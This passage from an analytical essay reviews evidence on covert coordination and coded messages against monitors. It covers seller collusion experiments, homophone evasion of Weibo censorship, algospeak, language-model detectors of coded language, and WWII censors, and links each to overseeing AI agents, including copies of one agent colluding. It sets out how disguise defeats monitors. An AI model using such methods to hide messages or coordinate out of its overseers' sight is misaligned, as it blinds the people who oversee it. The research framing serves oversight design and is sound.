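Sellers in a market face such a conflict, since each can gain by undercutting the others. In theory, sellers who compete repeatedly can keep prices high without communicating, and experiments can test whether they do.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, put 168 students into markets with two, four, six or eight sellers. Each seller set a price between 0 and 100 for an identical product that cost nothing to make. The cheapest seller served all the customers, and sellers who tied for the lowest price shared them. Most groups played at least 20 rounds without communicating, then at least 20 more in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round.

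Chat raised profits in markets of every size. Collusion was easier with fewer sellers, with or without chat, but the gain from chat was greatest in medium-sized markets. This is probably partly because two sellers often keep prices up without talking, so they gain less from it.

The result for eight sellers is surprising in view of the theory. Each of n sellers gets 1/n of the profit by sticking to the high price, but can take all of it for one round by undercutting slightly. The condition for a stable high price then becomes

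δ ≥ (n − 1) / n,

where δ is again the value of a euro earned in the next round. For eight sellers the threshold is 0.875. After round 20, the chance of a further round was only 5/6, or about 0.83, so on this calculation eight sellers had no stable way to collude. Chat increased their profits all the same. An overseer who relied on the calculation to rule out collusion in a large group would have been wrong.

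In six of the four-seller markets the order was reversed, so the sellers chatted first and then had to play in silence. They still colluded successfully. As with Galantucci's pads, closing the channel did not undo what the parties had agreed through it.

*The relative efficacy of price announcements and express communication for collusion* (Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) compared sellers who could not communicate, sellers who could announce a non-binding price, and sellers who could chat freely. The sellers were college students, and the 150 buyers were simulated. The competitive price was 54 or 55, and the common price that earned the sellers the most was 102.

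- In silence, collusion was rare among more than two sellers, as it had been in earlier experiments.
- Announcements let sellers coordinate on a high price only if there were two of them with identical costs. Two sellers with different costs charged more than they did in silence, but showed little sign of acting together. With more than two sellers, announcements did not make collusion any less rare.
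- Free chat led to coordinated high prices in every type of market, and made the most difference compared with announcements when there were more sellers or their costs differed.

This is fairly good evidence for channel restriction. Sellers who could send only a price lost most of the benefit of communicating, except in the simplest case. In the earlier experiments that Harrington and colleagues review, announcements typically raised prices at first, but prices then fell back towards the level reached without communication, whereas the effect of chat lasted. What sellers share seems to matter too. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that prices rose only slightly when sellers could exchange hard (verifiable) information, but substantially when they could exchange soft information, such as what they intended to do.

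The exception is still worrying for anyone who runs copies of a single AI agent, because two sellers in identical positions needed only a number to collude. Tacit collusion also leaves a monitor less to find. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, argue that firms may not bother to form a cartel where they can already keep prices up without one. A monitor that searches for incriminating talk could therefore find the least of it in markets where tacit collusion is easiest.

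### When talking carries a penalty

In some experiments, sellers paid a charge for each message or risked a fine whenever they all agreed to talk. Harrington and colleagues report that these measures tended to raise prices, though not every study found this effect. This may be because a seller who pays or takes a risk to send a message is more likely to mean it. The risk of a fine did not depend on what the sellers wrote, so they would have gained nothing by disguising their messages.

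More recent experiments have made the content of the chat matter and used machine learning to sort it by topic. Sellers who faced sanctions wrote less about fixing prices outright and relied more on indirect messages, which did little to raise prices. These hints fell short of an agreed code because the partner had to guess what they meant. The sellers were anonymous to each other and had no private history on which to base a code. Under those conditions, monitoring worked even though some of the talk became indirect, because indirect talk was worse at producing collusion.

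### Secrets in front of a listener

People who try to hide something while they talk often give it away. In *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, Wardlow Lane and colleagues asked speakers to describe an object, such as a triangle, that they and a listener could both see. The speakers could also see a larger triangle hidden from the listener, so saying "the small triangle" revealed that there was a bigger one. In half the trials, the experimenters told speakers to conceal what the hidden object was. According to *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, listeners could earn extra points by guessing it, and speakers were very likely to mention the size even when told to keep listeners from guessing.

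Liersch and Wardlow Lane (2012), in *Can you keep a secret?*, found that speakers were most likely to reveal a secret when they were both told to keep it and offered money for doing so. This weakens the usual objection that laboratory stakes are too small to bring out people's real skill, at least for slips of this kind. But the speakers had to talk on the spot, while someone writing a letter can reread it before sending it.

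A speaker can give less away to an eavesdropper by being ambiguous, but the partner may not understand either. Speakers tend to underestimate this risk. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), participants said ambiguous sentences with one particular meaning in mind and overestimated how often their partners understood it. In *The Closeness-Communication Bias* (2011), people overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. Close partners have the most shared background from which to make a code, but they may also be the least careful to check that it works. Neither experiment involved a secret, so applying the results to codes is an extrapolation.

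Partners can also become harder for outsiders to follow without intending to. When two people talk repeatedly about the same things, they settle on shorter ways to refer to them. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) found that these short references worked less well with people who had only overheard the earlier conversation. They explain such differences by common ground, the knowledge that two people treat as shared, and note that Clark and Schaefer (1987) applied the same theory to partners who deliberately concealed their references from overhearers. A confused partner can ask what a phrase means, but an overhearer has to guess, much like a monitor who only reads the messages. However, these overhearers were volunteers who listened to a conversation or two. A professional censor can compare thousands of letters, keep notes on particular writers and consult colleagues, and so may soon work out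 a private reference that baffles a volunteer.

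## Coded words on filtered social media

Social media users have more at stake than laboratory volunteers, and their monitors actually delete messages. A large site receives too many posts for people to read them all, so a program usually checks them first. Because posts are public, researchers can follow what happens to them. Some researchers have also submitted their own posts, so they knew how many there were to catch.

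### Keyword filters and human readers in China

Sina Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, carried about 100 million posts a day in the early 2010s. It checked new posts against a list of banned words and employed people to read posts and delete them. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts set up a social media site in China that only they could use, to find out how such systems work. They bought the software that real sites used and asked its support staff how to satisfy the government.

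A site could hold back any post that contained a listed word until a person had read it. Other posts appeared at once, though a censor might delete them later, usually within a day. The support staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. King and colleagues used this ratio to estimate that Chinese firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting those who worked for the government.

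In 2013 they also wrote 1,200 posts by hand and submitted them to 100 existing sites, randomly choosing which kinds of post each account sent. Automatic filters on 66 of the sites held back 40% of all 1,200 posts, and 63% of those held back never appeared.

Yet the filters contributed almost nothing to the censors' goal. Posts about protests or other events that might draw crowds were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than posts about other news. This was true whether the posts supported or criticised the government. Nearly all of the difference came from human censors who read the posts. If anything, the filters held back praise for the government more often than criticism. For example, posts in favour of a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more than posts against it.

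Government-run sites relied on the filters most. King and colleagues think staff at these sites were protecting themselves, since an employee who let a protest post through could lose their job. Owners of private sites wanted traffic, so they tended to publish posts first and delete them later.

All of these posts were in plain language, so the experiment shows what the censors were looking for, but not whether they could recognise it when users disguised it.

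### Sound-alike words on Weibo

Many Chinese characters share the same sound, so a writer can often swap a banned word for another that sounds almost the same. Weibo users had long done this by hand. The Chinese for "river crab" sounds nearly the same as the word for "harmonise", which was slang for censorship, and river crabs became a way to protest against censorship. A censor can add a popular substitute like this to the list of banned words.

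Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, tested substitutes that are harder to list. For each banned word, their program generated 20 sound-alikes made of common characters and picked one at random each time. They took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and posted each one twice from a set of 12 new accounts, once in the original wording and once with sound-alikes. They checked every minute for 48 hours which posts were still visible.

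| | Original wording | Sound-alike wording |
|---|---|---|
| Posts submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Posts that became visible to others | 552 (91%) | 576 (95%) |
| Visible posts gone after 48 hours, for any reason | 226 (41%) | 239 (41%) |
| Posts that Weibo deleted while the account was still active | 31 | 177 |
| Average time before such a deletion | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

Posts with sound-alikes thus lasted three times as long on average as posts with the original wording, but about the same share of both were gone after two days. The threefold difference is less reliable than it looks, because it covers only posts that Weibo deleted from active accounts. Weibo also blocked or froze six of the 12 accounts, which removed 195 of the 226 original posts and 62 of the 239 rewritten ones. The paper does not report how long those posts lasted, so the average for the original wording is based on just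 31 posts. The similarity after 48 hours also depends partly on which accounts Weibo happened to close, since closing an account removes all its posts.

Weibo was lenient with the original wording too. It refused only 17 of the 1,216 posts outright, and most of the originals became visible even though Weibo had censored all of them before. The researchers suggest this was because the new accounts had no followers and many of the topics were old news. Weibo did delete a larger share of the posts whose originals were more recent.

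With those reservations, the results fit the system King and colleagues described. A keyword filter catches posts instantly, but only if they contain a listed word. Other posts stay up until a person reads them, which seems to have taken a few hours on Weibo. Disguising words delayed detection but had much less effect on the share of posts Weibo eventually caught. Four hours may be enough for someone announcing a protest for the same evening, but they are of little use to someone who wants to leave a permanent record.

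In a second experiment, 22 native speakers of Chinese read the rewritten posts, with three people reading each one, to test whether the disguised text was still understandable. For 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of the three said they had no difficulty understanding the content. They seem to have grasped the gist more than the exact words, since they guessed every original word correctly in only 30% of readings. The instructions told them that some words had been replaced by sound-alikes, so an unsuspecting reader might have been more confused. A writer's regular followers, however, would probably know the topic and find the posts easier to understand.

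### The price of blocking every sound-alike

If Weibo had added all the sound-alikes to its list, it would also have caught innocent posts, because sound-alikes turn up by chance in ordinary text. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues counted these chance matches in 11.7 million public posts, scaled the result up to the site's daily traffic, and estimated about 47,000 innocent posts per banned word per day. For the 422 banned words they had identified, that comes to nearly 20 million posts a day, or a fifth of everything posted on Weibo.

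The true number of innocent posts blocked may be higher. The procedure printed in the paper divides the matches for each banned word by the number of its sound-alikes, so 47,000 appears to be the daily figure for blocking just one sound-alike. Blocking all 20 would then catch about 940,000 innocent posts per banned word per day. The total for 422 banned words would be less than 422 times as much, because many posts would match several words. On either reading, the filter would wreck the site for ordinary users.

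The alternative is to have people read the matching posts. A practised censor can read about 50 a minute, so 47,000 posts would take over 15 hours. Checking the matches for all 422 words would then take around 830 people working eight-hour shifts. If the 47,000 is too low, more people would be needed, but no more than some 4,200, who could read every post on Weibo at the same speed. That is a large staff for one company, but plausible in an industry that employed at least 50,000 censors. However, they would have little more than a second for each post and would surely miss some codes.

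### Language models join the censors

Chinese companies kept hiring human readers. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* cites a count of more than 1.7 million job advertisements related to censorship between 2015 and 2022. It also cites a 2019 Chinese report that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had over 3,000 censors in one city alone.

AI now does some of this work. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian policy institute ASPI, reports that China's Communist Party uses large language models to automate censorship. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 items, with instructions for AI models to sort content into 38 categories and rank its sensitivity. Nobody has established where the dataset came from, but some analysts take it as a sign that programs are replacing thousands of human censors.

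According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, AI tools scan posts first, but human reviewers still make the final decision, particularly in ambiguous cases. Coded slang is one reason people are still needed, because understanding it often takes deep familiarity with Chinese culture. This also makes it hard to outsource the preparation of sensitive data to foreign workers.

*Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) notes that people who post abuse in Chinese increasingly disguise it with sound-alikes, dialect slang and puns, and cites research in which language models struggled with such disguises. In *Breaking the Cloak!*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a two-step defence. A program first looks for anything that sounds like a word on a list of abusive terms. A language model then checks each match in context and discards the harmless ones.

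Ma and colleagues report better results than existing methods on two collections of abusive posts. They did not test political posts, but their design is directly relevant to the problem on Weibo. A broad match does much less damage when it only selects posts for a second reader that works at a program's speed than when it blocks posts by itself. The damage then depends on how often the second reader makes mistakes.

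### Instagram's restricted tags

Platforms outside China have also tried to control what people can find by restricting particular words. In 2012, after critical press coverage, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr announced measures against posts that promote eating disorders. Instagram stopped showing results for some hashtags and displayed a warning before the results for others.

Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, examined 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. Users replaced restricted tags with variants, such as the title's misspelling of "thighgap", and the variants became more complex over time. Communities that used the variants had 15% to 30% higher participation and support for eating disorders. Posts with the variant tags also contained more toxic content and more about self-harm.

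The restrictions may not have caused this. The people who bothered to learn a new spelling were probably the most committed members already, so as a group they would be more active even if the restrictions had changed nobody's behaviour. The figures also leave out people who gave up looking, or who never saw the posts because the usual tags no longer led to them.

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024), which compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok, gives some reason to think that moderation helps. Users sought support and voiced concerns in much the same way on all three, but platforms with weaker moderation, such as Twitter/X, had echo chambers that amplified the promotion of anorexia. The platforms differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of moderation either.

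Some users stopped relying on tags. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, used methods other than hashtag searches to look for accounts that promoted eating disorders. She coded 1,612 posts from 74 public Instagram accounts and 1,000 posts from 50 Tumblr blogs. Only 779 of the 2,612 posts, or 30%, had a hashtag. Users recognised each other by other signals, and the platforms' recommendation systems led interested people to similar material. After Gerrard followed some relevant topics on Tumblr, the site suggested posts and blogs to her on its front page and by email.

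This looks like displacement, and Gerrard reads it that way. In *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), she describes users who first changed the spelling of their tags and later avoided tags and other textual clues. But her count was taken at one point in time, with no comparable figure from before 2012 or for users with nothing to hide, many of whom also post without hashtags. It does show that a monitor that looked only at tags would have missed about 70% of these posts. The companies' own recommendation systems were, in effect, an unmodelled channel.

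### Writing for strangers

People call this kind of disguise "algospeak" when its purpose is to get past a platform's algorithms. The word became common with TikTok, where creators avoid terms they believe the platform will suppress. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) draws on a 2023 study in which Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed TikTok creators and collected 70 examples. Steen and colleagues describe algospeak as a direct response to moderation. Creators who use it want a broad audience to understand them and are trying to hide their meaning only from the algorithms.

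In another qualitative study of TikTok from the same year, Calhoun and Fawcett found that creators altered spellings, sounds and word forms, and used gestures. A filter that checks only captions cannot detect a gesture. Interviews and close readings like these are useful for learning the variety of methods and why people use them, but they can't show how often a method works. Creators may also be wrong about what the platform suppresses.

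Dog whistles are also meant to exclude people. Citing Mendelsohn and colleagues, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) describes them as expressions that seem innocuous to a general audience but have a specific meaning for an in-group. Politicians can use them to address some voters without alarming the rest. In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues tried to uncover such expressions with language models several generations older than today's. Dog whistles are harder to filter than misspellings because the words are ordinary and correctly spelled. A filter could catch them only by banning words that many people use innocently, the same difficulty Weibo had with sound-alikes.

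### What newer models detect

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested whether language models can spot coded language in general. Two trained annotators read 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky, a site similar to Twitter, and found coded language in 45% of them. The researchers had chosen many of the posts because they contained suspicious words, so the share on the platforms is much lower.

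Three models then judged the same posts. In one version, they received a plain prompt with four examples, and in others the prompt also included a guide to the ways people encode meaning. Firoozfar and colleagues wrote the most complete guide, which had 11 categories. They repeated the test on 800 Chinese reviews of restaurants and other businesses from the collection Wan and colleagues had built.

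| Model | English, plain prompt | English, full guide | Chinese, plain prompt | Chinese, full guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 84% | 58% | 70% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 80% | 83% | 55% | 63% |

Answering "no code" every time would have scored 55% in English and 51% in Chinese. Two older kinds of classifier, trained on the words or letter sequences in the English posts, scored 68%. In English, reading for meaning therefore worked clearly better than matching words or letters. In Chinese, two of the three models scored not far above guessing with only the plain prompt.

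The models were also better at detecting that a post contained a coded expression than at locating the expression. They located between 48% and 62% of the coded expressions in the English posts with the plain prompt, and between 59% and 66% with the full guide.

Ordinary words with an agreed second meaning were among the hardest to detect. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 80% of posts with altered spellings, but only 56% of posts that used a familiar word or symbol in a new sense. With the full guide, it flagged 94% and 71%. These new senses resemble Ruth's use of "aunt", except that many people on the platform already know them, so a model could have learned them from their posts.

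Firoozfar and colleagues also tried four older guides that covered fewer methods. Two of them made GPT-5.4 less accurate than it was with no guide, and three did the same to Sonnet 4.6. A monitor with an incomplete list of tricks may pay less attention to everything else. This is a practical worry for an overseer who, like Lampson, cannot be sure that a list is complete.

Wan and colleagues had earlier tested other models on their Chinese reviews, which came from Google Maps and covered US businesses. Customers had hidden complaints in reviews that looked positive or neutral. One such complaint, "newspaper eat", appears in the paper's title and sounds like the Chinese for "not tasty" spoken quickly. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of its flags were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92%, but only 67% of its flags were correct. The older DeepSeek model seems to have done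 better here than its successor did in the later test with a plain prompt. The samples differed, but Wan and colleagues also gave their models a definition of coded language and examples of the reviewers' methods, which suggests that a monitor's performance depends a good deal on what it has been told to look for.

### Being understood and being undetected

Somebody who disguises a message more heavily makes it harder for the monitor to recognise, but also harder for the audience to understand. Fillies and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that both effects follow an S-shaped curve. Let d be the amount of disguise, for example the number of altered words in a sentence. The share of readers who still understand the sentence is then roughly

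U(d) = 1 / (1 + exp[α(d − β)]).

Here β is the amount of disguise d at which half of the readers no longer understand the message, and α determines how abruptly this happens. When d is small, altering one more word makes little difference because readers can infer its meaning from the rest of the sentence. Around β, each further altered word loses many readers. Well beyond β, it loses few because most readers already don't understand the message. The chance D(d) that a monitor detects the message follows a curve of the same shape, with its own β.

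The evader wants readers to understand the message without the monitor detecting it, and so chooses the d that maximises U(d) × [1 − D(d)]. Suppose that α is 1.5 for both curves, that readers stop understanding at around four altered words, and that the monitor stops detecting the message at around two. The best choice is then three altered words. About 82% of readers understand the message, the monitor misses it 82% of the time, and the product is 67%. If the two thresholds are swapped, three words is still the best choice, but the product falls to 3%. The evader's success therefore depends on whether the monitor fails at fewer altered words than readers do.

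To test the idea, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. A researcher disguised each sentence in seven ways, each to five degrees, which made 700 examples. Seven language models then acted as monitors, judging whether a sentence contained misinformation, and as readers, trying to restore the changed words.

More disguise lowered detection for most combinations of model and method, and lowered understanding for about two-thirds of them. The S-shaped curve usually fit the detection results well, but fit the understanding results less well. The method of disguise mattered more than the model. Altered spellings and sound-alikes, which had worked against Instagram's tag filter and Weibo's word list, had little effect. GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of sentences with five misspelled words.

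Code words fooled the models more often, but they also made the sentences harder for the models to decode. GPT-4o-mini missed half of the sentences once they contained about 2.7 code words, or 3.7 according to an appendix. The threshold at which it failed to restore the words in half of the sentences was less than one code word. All seven models lost the ability to restore code words before they lost the ability to flag the sentence, which is the bad case for the evader in the example above.

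The experiment had no human readers, however, so its results are limited evidence of what people would understand. A language model that sees a code word without context is a poor substitute for someone who has followed the writer for months. Shared background raises the readers' threshold, as Fillies and colleagues point out, and could reverse the order of the two thresholds. All 20 sentences were also misinformation, so a model that labelled any garbled sentence as misinformation would have scored perfectly on detection. The researchers found that models could sometimes flag a sentence without being able to work out what it meant.

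Codes that people really used show some evidence of the same trade-off. Wan and colleagues found 184 different coded expressions in their reviews, 111 of which occurred only once. The most common, a playful spelling of an everyday word, occurred 102 times and hid very little. Codes spread when they were funny or easy to recognise, and became less secret as they spread. Some of the codes that occurred only once baffled even the annotators, who were native Chinese speakers. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues mention a similar result from earlier work on Chinese nicknames for censored topics. Names made up by people were more entertaining than names generated by a program, but were easier for an automatic decoder to uncover.

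### Why most alarms may be false

Coded language is rare in ordinary text. When Wan and colleagues checked 5,391 restaurant reviews by hand, they found codes in only 19, or 0.35%. Their full collection contains far more because they then searched for them. A monitor's score on such a collection can misrepresent how well it would work in practice.

If the test covered the whole collection of 7,744 reviews, of which 900 contained codes, DeepSeek-V3.2's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the innocent reviews. Among 100,000 ordinary restaurant reviews, about 350 would contain a code. At the same rates, the model would find 280 of those and wrongly flag about 3,100 innocent reviews, so 11 out of 12 flags would be wrong, compared with one in four on the test. This probably overstates the problem somewhat, since about a fifth of the innocent reviews in the collection were near misses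 that the search had turned up. But even with a false alarm rate of 1%, most of the flags would be wrong.

Even a correct flag may not justify action. Firoozfar and colleagues note that vulnerable people use coded language to discuss sensitive subjects safely, and that a detector cannot tell them from people who mean harm. They recommend using the detector to select posts for further review, not to delete them automatically. In eating disorder communities, for example, moderators might silence people who are looking for support.

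Bluesky's moderators seem to have made the opposite choice, accepting many misses in return for few false alarms. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) analysed the 10.6 million labels the service applied in 2025. The study's annotators judged about 84% of the labels correct, but by their judgement the service had labelled only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample. Those posts included all kinds of harmful content, and most may not have used coded language.

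### How long each kind of monitor kept up

Filters that match the form of a word fell behind almost at once. A user can invent a new spelling in seconds, and a program that picks sound-alikes at random can switch before the old ones are banned. Operators update their lists. King and colleagues obtained one dated April 2013 and found that by early July sites were already filtering words connected with later events. But a delay of weeks is long when a post needs only a few hours to reach its readers. Instagram users were still making their variants more complex two years after the company restricted the original tags.

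People who read for meaning did much better, but they were slow. Weibo's censors apparently needed hours. On Bluesky, automatic labels for sexual and graphic images take seconds, while labels that require more judgement take hours or days. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) found that platforms took several days to weeks to remove illegal content, and in some cases up to a year. Faster removal may also produce more false alarms, according to the audit.

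Language models could close much of this gap, because they process text at a program's speed and can identify its meaning despite misspellings. It is unclear how long they will stay ahead. The 2026 tests covered only codes that people had already used or that researchers had made up. The Google Maps reviews date from 2022 or earlier, so the models may have been trained on some of those codes. Firoozfar and colleagues expect many new codes to recombine known methods, which a good guide can cover, but expect others to use new methods and require a new guide.

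Social media users also had to choose codes that strangers could guess, because they wanted strangers to understand them. A capable monitor can often guess those codes too. Ruth and Tom only need to understand each other, so they can agree on a code that gives an outsider nothing to guess from, and use it once a month. The detection rates from social media therefore probably overstate how well a monitor would find a private code between two parties.

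## Wartime censors who reworded and banned messages

Spies in the Second World War resembled Ruth and Tom more than most social media users do. A spy wrote to a particular reader, often in a code agreed beforehand, and knew that a censor might open the letter. The United States set up its Office of Censorship on 19 December 1941, twelve days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1945 the Office's director, the journalist Byron Price, published an official report on its work. *The war on words* (McDaniel, 1972) draws on that report and on letters from Price.

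### How the censors divided the work

At its peak in February 1943, the Office had 14,462 employees. More than 10,000 worked on the mail, and over a million letters a day passed through their stations. That is about 100 letters a day for each mail worker, or one every five minutes of an eight-hour shift, though they did not read every letter. The figures are rough, since PBS gives only a million letters a week for 1942. Each week the Office also monitored about 350,000 overseas cables and telegrams and 25,000 international telephone calls.

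Most postal censors were ordinary citizens with little more than a week's training. They first compared the addresses on an envelope with a watch list and examined any letter that matched. They also looked for the handwriting of known suspects, because suspects could easily change their addresses.

Kahn's *The CodeBreakers*, a history of secret writing, describes the largest censorship station, in New York, which had about 4,500 postal examiners. The station recorded their jobs and hobbies so that an accountant could check a balance sheet and a gardener could judge a letter about tulips. One examiner was uneasy about a letter from Germany that gave a prisoner of war the winning times of a swimmer called Gertrude. A colleague who swam said the times were impossible, and they turned out to be the speed of a new fighter plane.

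Censors sent suspicious letters to specialists. About 70 people looked for codes, and about 30 technicians tested for invisible ink by brushing different chemicals across the page. The technicians tested every suspicious letter, a random share of ordinary mail, and sometimes a week's letters to and from one city. This method missed some inks, so the hardest cases went to a laboratory in Washington. Its head, Pierce (1945), wrote that recognising enemy agents' letters had depended on many factors besides chemical tests.

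Codes were harder to deal with than inks. Examiners usually had only one letter to work from, and often could not tell whether odd phrasing hid a message or the writer just wrote badly. Early in the war, they could spend at most half an hour on a suspected cipher. If they could not solve it, they had no proof of an offence and were not supposed to alter the letter. Sometimes they altered it anyway, to destroy any code it might contain.

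Britain employed about 10,000 censors. The National Archives' *Code Section War History* describes a section that looked for codes and double meanings in letters entering and leaving the country, including those of prisoners on both sides. British censors also examined all outgoing cables at the cable offices, according to MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*.

### The cable about Father

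Under the American rules of February 1942, a censor could pass a cable, delay it, paraphrase it, delete part of it, suppress it, cancel it, return it for correction or refer it to the chief cable censor. Kahn confirms that censors sometimes paraphrased cables to destroy a possible hidden message. Neither he nor McDaniel reports how often they did so, or how many codes it disrupted. Rewording was practical for cables because they were short. Postal censors could not have reworded a million letters a day, so they cut out passages instead.

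The best-known example is a story in which a censor changes "Father is dead" to "Father is deceased" in a cable and sends it on. The recipient soon replies, "Is Father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the choice of word carried a hidden meaning.

The cable about Father may be genuine, but it is too poorly attested to count as evidence that paraphrasing worked. Kahn, whose book first appeared in 1967, calls it a classic tale and dates it to the First World War, but gives no names, place or source. Earlier versions may exist, but none is easy to find, so about half a century separates the supposed event from the printed story. Comic stories about censors were already popular during the First World War. *Humours of the Censor*, a 1915 newspaper column on Papers Past, repeats one usually regarded as apocryphal. Similar stories also appear in different settings. Kahn tells of an American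 examiner who knitted a sweater to check the instructions in a letter, while *Censorship*, a 1940 piece on Papers Past, has Russian frontier guards poring over a traveller's knitting book.

The story does show how paraphrasing could work. The hidden message depended on which of two synonyms the sender chose, so the censor destroyed it by changing the word, without knowing it was there. The reply then exposed the code, because a bereaved relative would hardly care which word was correct. Denamganaï's test for AI agents looks for the same kind of reaction to exact wording. But the censor discovered the code only because the recipient was careless. A more cautious recipient would have sent condolences instead.

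Rewording would also have failed if the cable's meaning had carried the signal. Kahn describes two German spies in Britain, Haicke Janssen and Wilhelm Roos, who posed as businessmen and wired orders for cigars from port towns. An order for 5,000 Coronas for Newcastle, for example, would mean five cruisers were in port there. Any faithful paraphrase would have kept the number and the town. According to Kahn, a censor caught them by questioning how people in these towns could smoke so many cigars. A firing squad shot both men in July 1915.

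### Chess, flowers and loose stamps

Censors could block a code without finding it by removing whatever might carry it. The American Office of Censorship banned or altered whole classes of items, whether or not it suspected the sender.

| Item | What the censors did | Signal they feared | Cost to ordinary senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess by post | Stopped international games | The moves | Players could not finish their games |
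| Crosswords | Took them out of letters | Words in the puzzle | The recipient lost the puzzle |
| Newspaper clippings | Took them out | Letters marked in invisible ink | Families could not share news this way |
| Children's scribbles | Took them out | A map under the scribble | Grandparents lost the drawing |
| Loose stamps | Swapped them for others of equal total value | The number and denominations | Very little, except to collectors |
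| Blank paper | Swapped it for other paper | Invisible ink | Almost nothing |
| Flower orders by cable | First left the flower and date to the florist, then banned most international orders | The flower, its colour, the number or the date | At first less choice, later no flowers |
| Song requests on the radio | Refused requests by telephone or telegraph, and made stations hold posted ones for an irregular time | The song and when it played | The song came late or not at all |

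The swaps were the measures that burdened ordinary people least. A relative who received stamps of the same value could still post letters with them, but a spy could no longer rely on their number or denominations to carry a message. The New York station likewise once moved the hands on a shipment of watches and rearranged the watches, in case their positions encoded something. These measures resemble the random numbering of computer programs, which closed a channel with negligible overhead. They work only when the recipient doesn't need the detail that the censor changes. A chess player, for example, needs to know the exact move. Vice's *The Spy Who Checkmated Me* reports that censors blotted out the board on servicemen's playing cards, which made it impossible to continue the game.

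Letting florists choose the flowers could have been a similarly easy solution, but the censors did not think it was enough. In August 1943 the American and British authorities agreed to stop flower orders by cable between the United States and Europe, perhaps because the recipient would learn that somebody had placed an order even if it gave no details.

Businesses resisted more effectively than chess players. When the war began in September 1939, the Allies banned all codes in cables, including the commercial codebooks that firms used for ordinary trade. Under pressure from firms, they allowed four of these codes by the end of December and five more in April 1940. The United States later permitted the same nine. To use a private code, a firm needed a special licence and had to give the censors 15 copies of the codebook. Firms could then keep using codes, and the censors could read their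 messages.

Radio stations had to give up some programmes as well as song requests. About a year before Pearl Harbor, a military intelligence officer tested whether he could hide a message in a broadcast interview with the boxer Max Baer. The message was about the sailing of the liner Queen Elizabeth, and nobody outside the test noticed it, including Baer and the announcer. The Office later had stations stop interviewing people in the street. Price estimated that this alone cost them tens of millions of dollars, although extra wartime advertising more than made up for the loss.

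It is hard to tell how many real signals the bans stopped. Vice found little information on whether spies had ever used chess games, and its main example comes from a 1918 magazine story about an unnamed actress. Price's own report, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Censorship is essential in wartime, and we are at war*, says only that chess symbols "might or might not be entirely innocent". If no spies used chess, the ban may have deterred them, or they may never have wanted to use it.

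Censors removed references to ship movements from international cables and calls. One apparent sign that this worked is an official claim, cited by McDaniel, that there was no report during the war of a merchant ship being lost because the enemy had intercepted such a message. He notes that the claim is cautiously worded. The owners of a sunken ship would seldom have known how the submarine found it.

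The censors also applied their rules unevenly. In early 1942 they cut articles out of copies of the *Los Angeles Times* bound for Mexico, while Texas newspapers that presumably carried the same syndicated articles arrived intact. Later censors nevertheless kept long lists of banned items. *Recht Besatzungsmacht Deutschland 1947* (1947) reproduces postal rules for occupied Germany that prohibited chess problems, crosswords, shorthand, music manuscripts and Braille. Blind correspondents must have lost much more from these rules than people who wanted to send crosswords.

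### Letters that came back from Buenos Aires

In January 1942 a woman in Seattle gave the FBI a letter that the Argentine post office had returned to her because the address was wrong. The envelope named her as the sender, but she had not written the letter and knew nobody in Buenos Aires. It mentioned a broken doll in a grass skirt and said the writer expected the damage to be repaired by the first week of February. Shortly afterwards a woman in Ohio received a similar letter, also returned from Buenos Aires, which said a Mr Shaw would soon be back at work.

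The Office of Censorship then checked all mail to the address in Buenos Aires and intercepted more odd letters about dolls. The supposed senders all knew Velvalee Dickinson, who sold dolls to international customers from a shop in New York. Investigators believed that the dolls stood for warships under repair and that "Mr Shaw" was the USS Shaw. The FBI arrested Dickinson in January 1944, two years after the woman in Seattle came forward. A court sentenced her to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine for evading censorship. According to McDaniel, prosecutors apparently had no proof that she had contacted an enemy, so a more serious charge would have been difficult.

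Dickinson's letters might have seemed harmless to an examiner who knew that she sold dolls. Because they were wrongly addressed, they were returned to the women named as senders, who knew they had not written them. An overseer could run the same check deliberately by asking supposed senders to confirm a sample of their messages. But censorship was only a few weeks old when the first letter came to light, so the case is weak evidence of how well the larger organisation of 1943 would have done.

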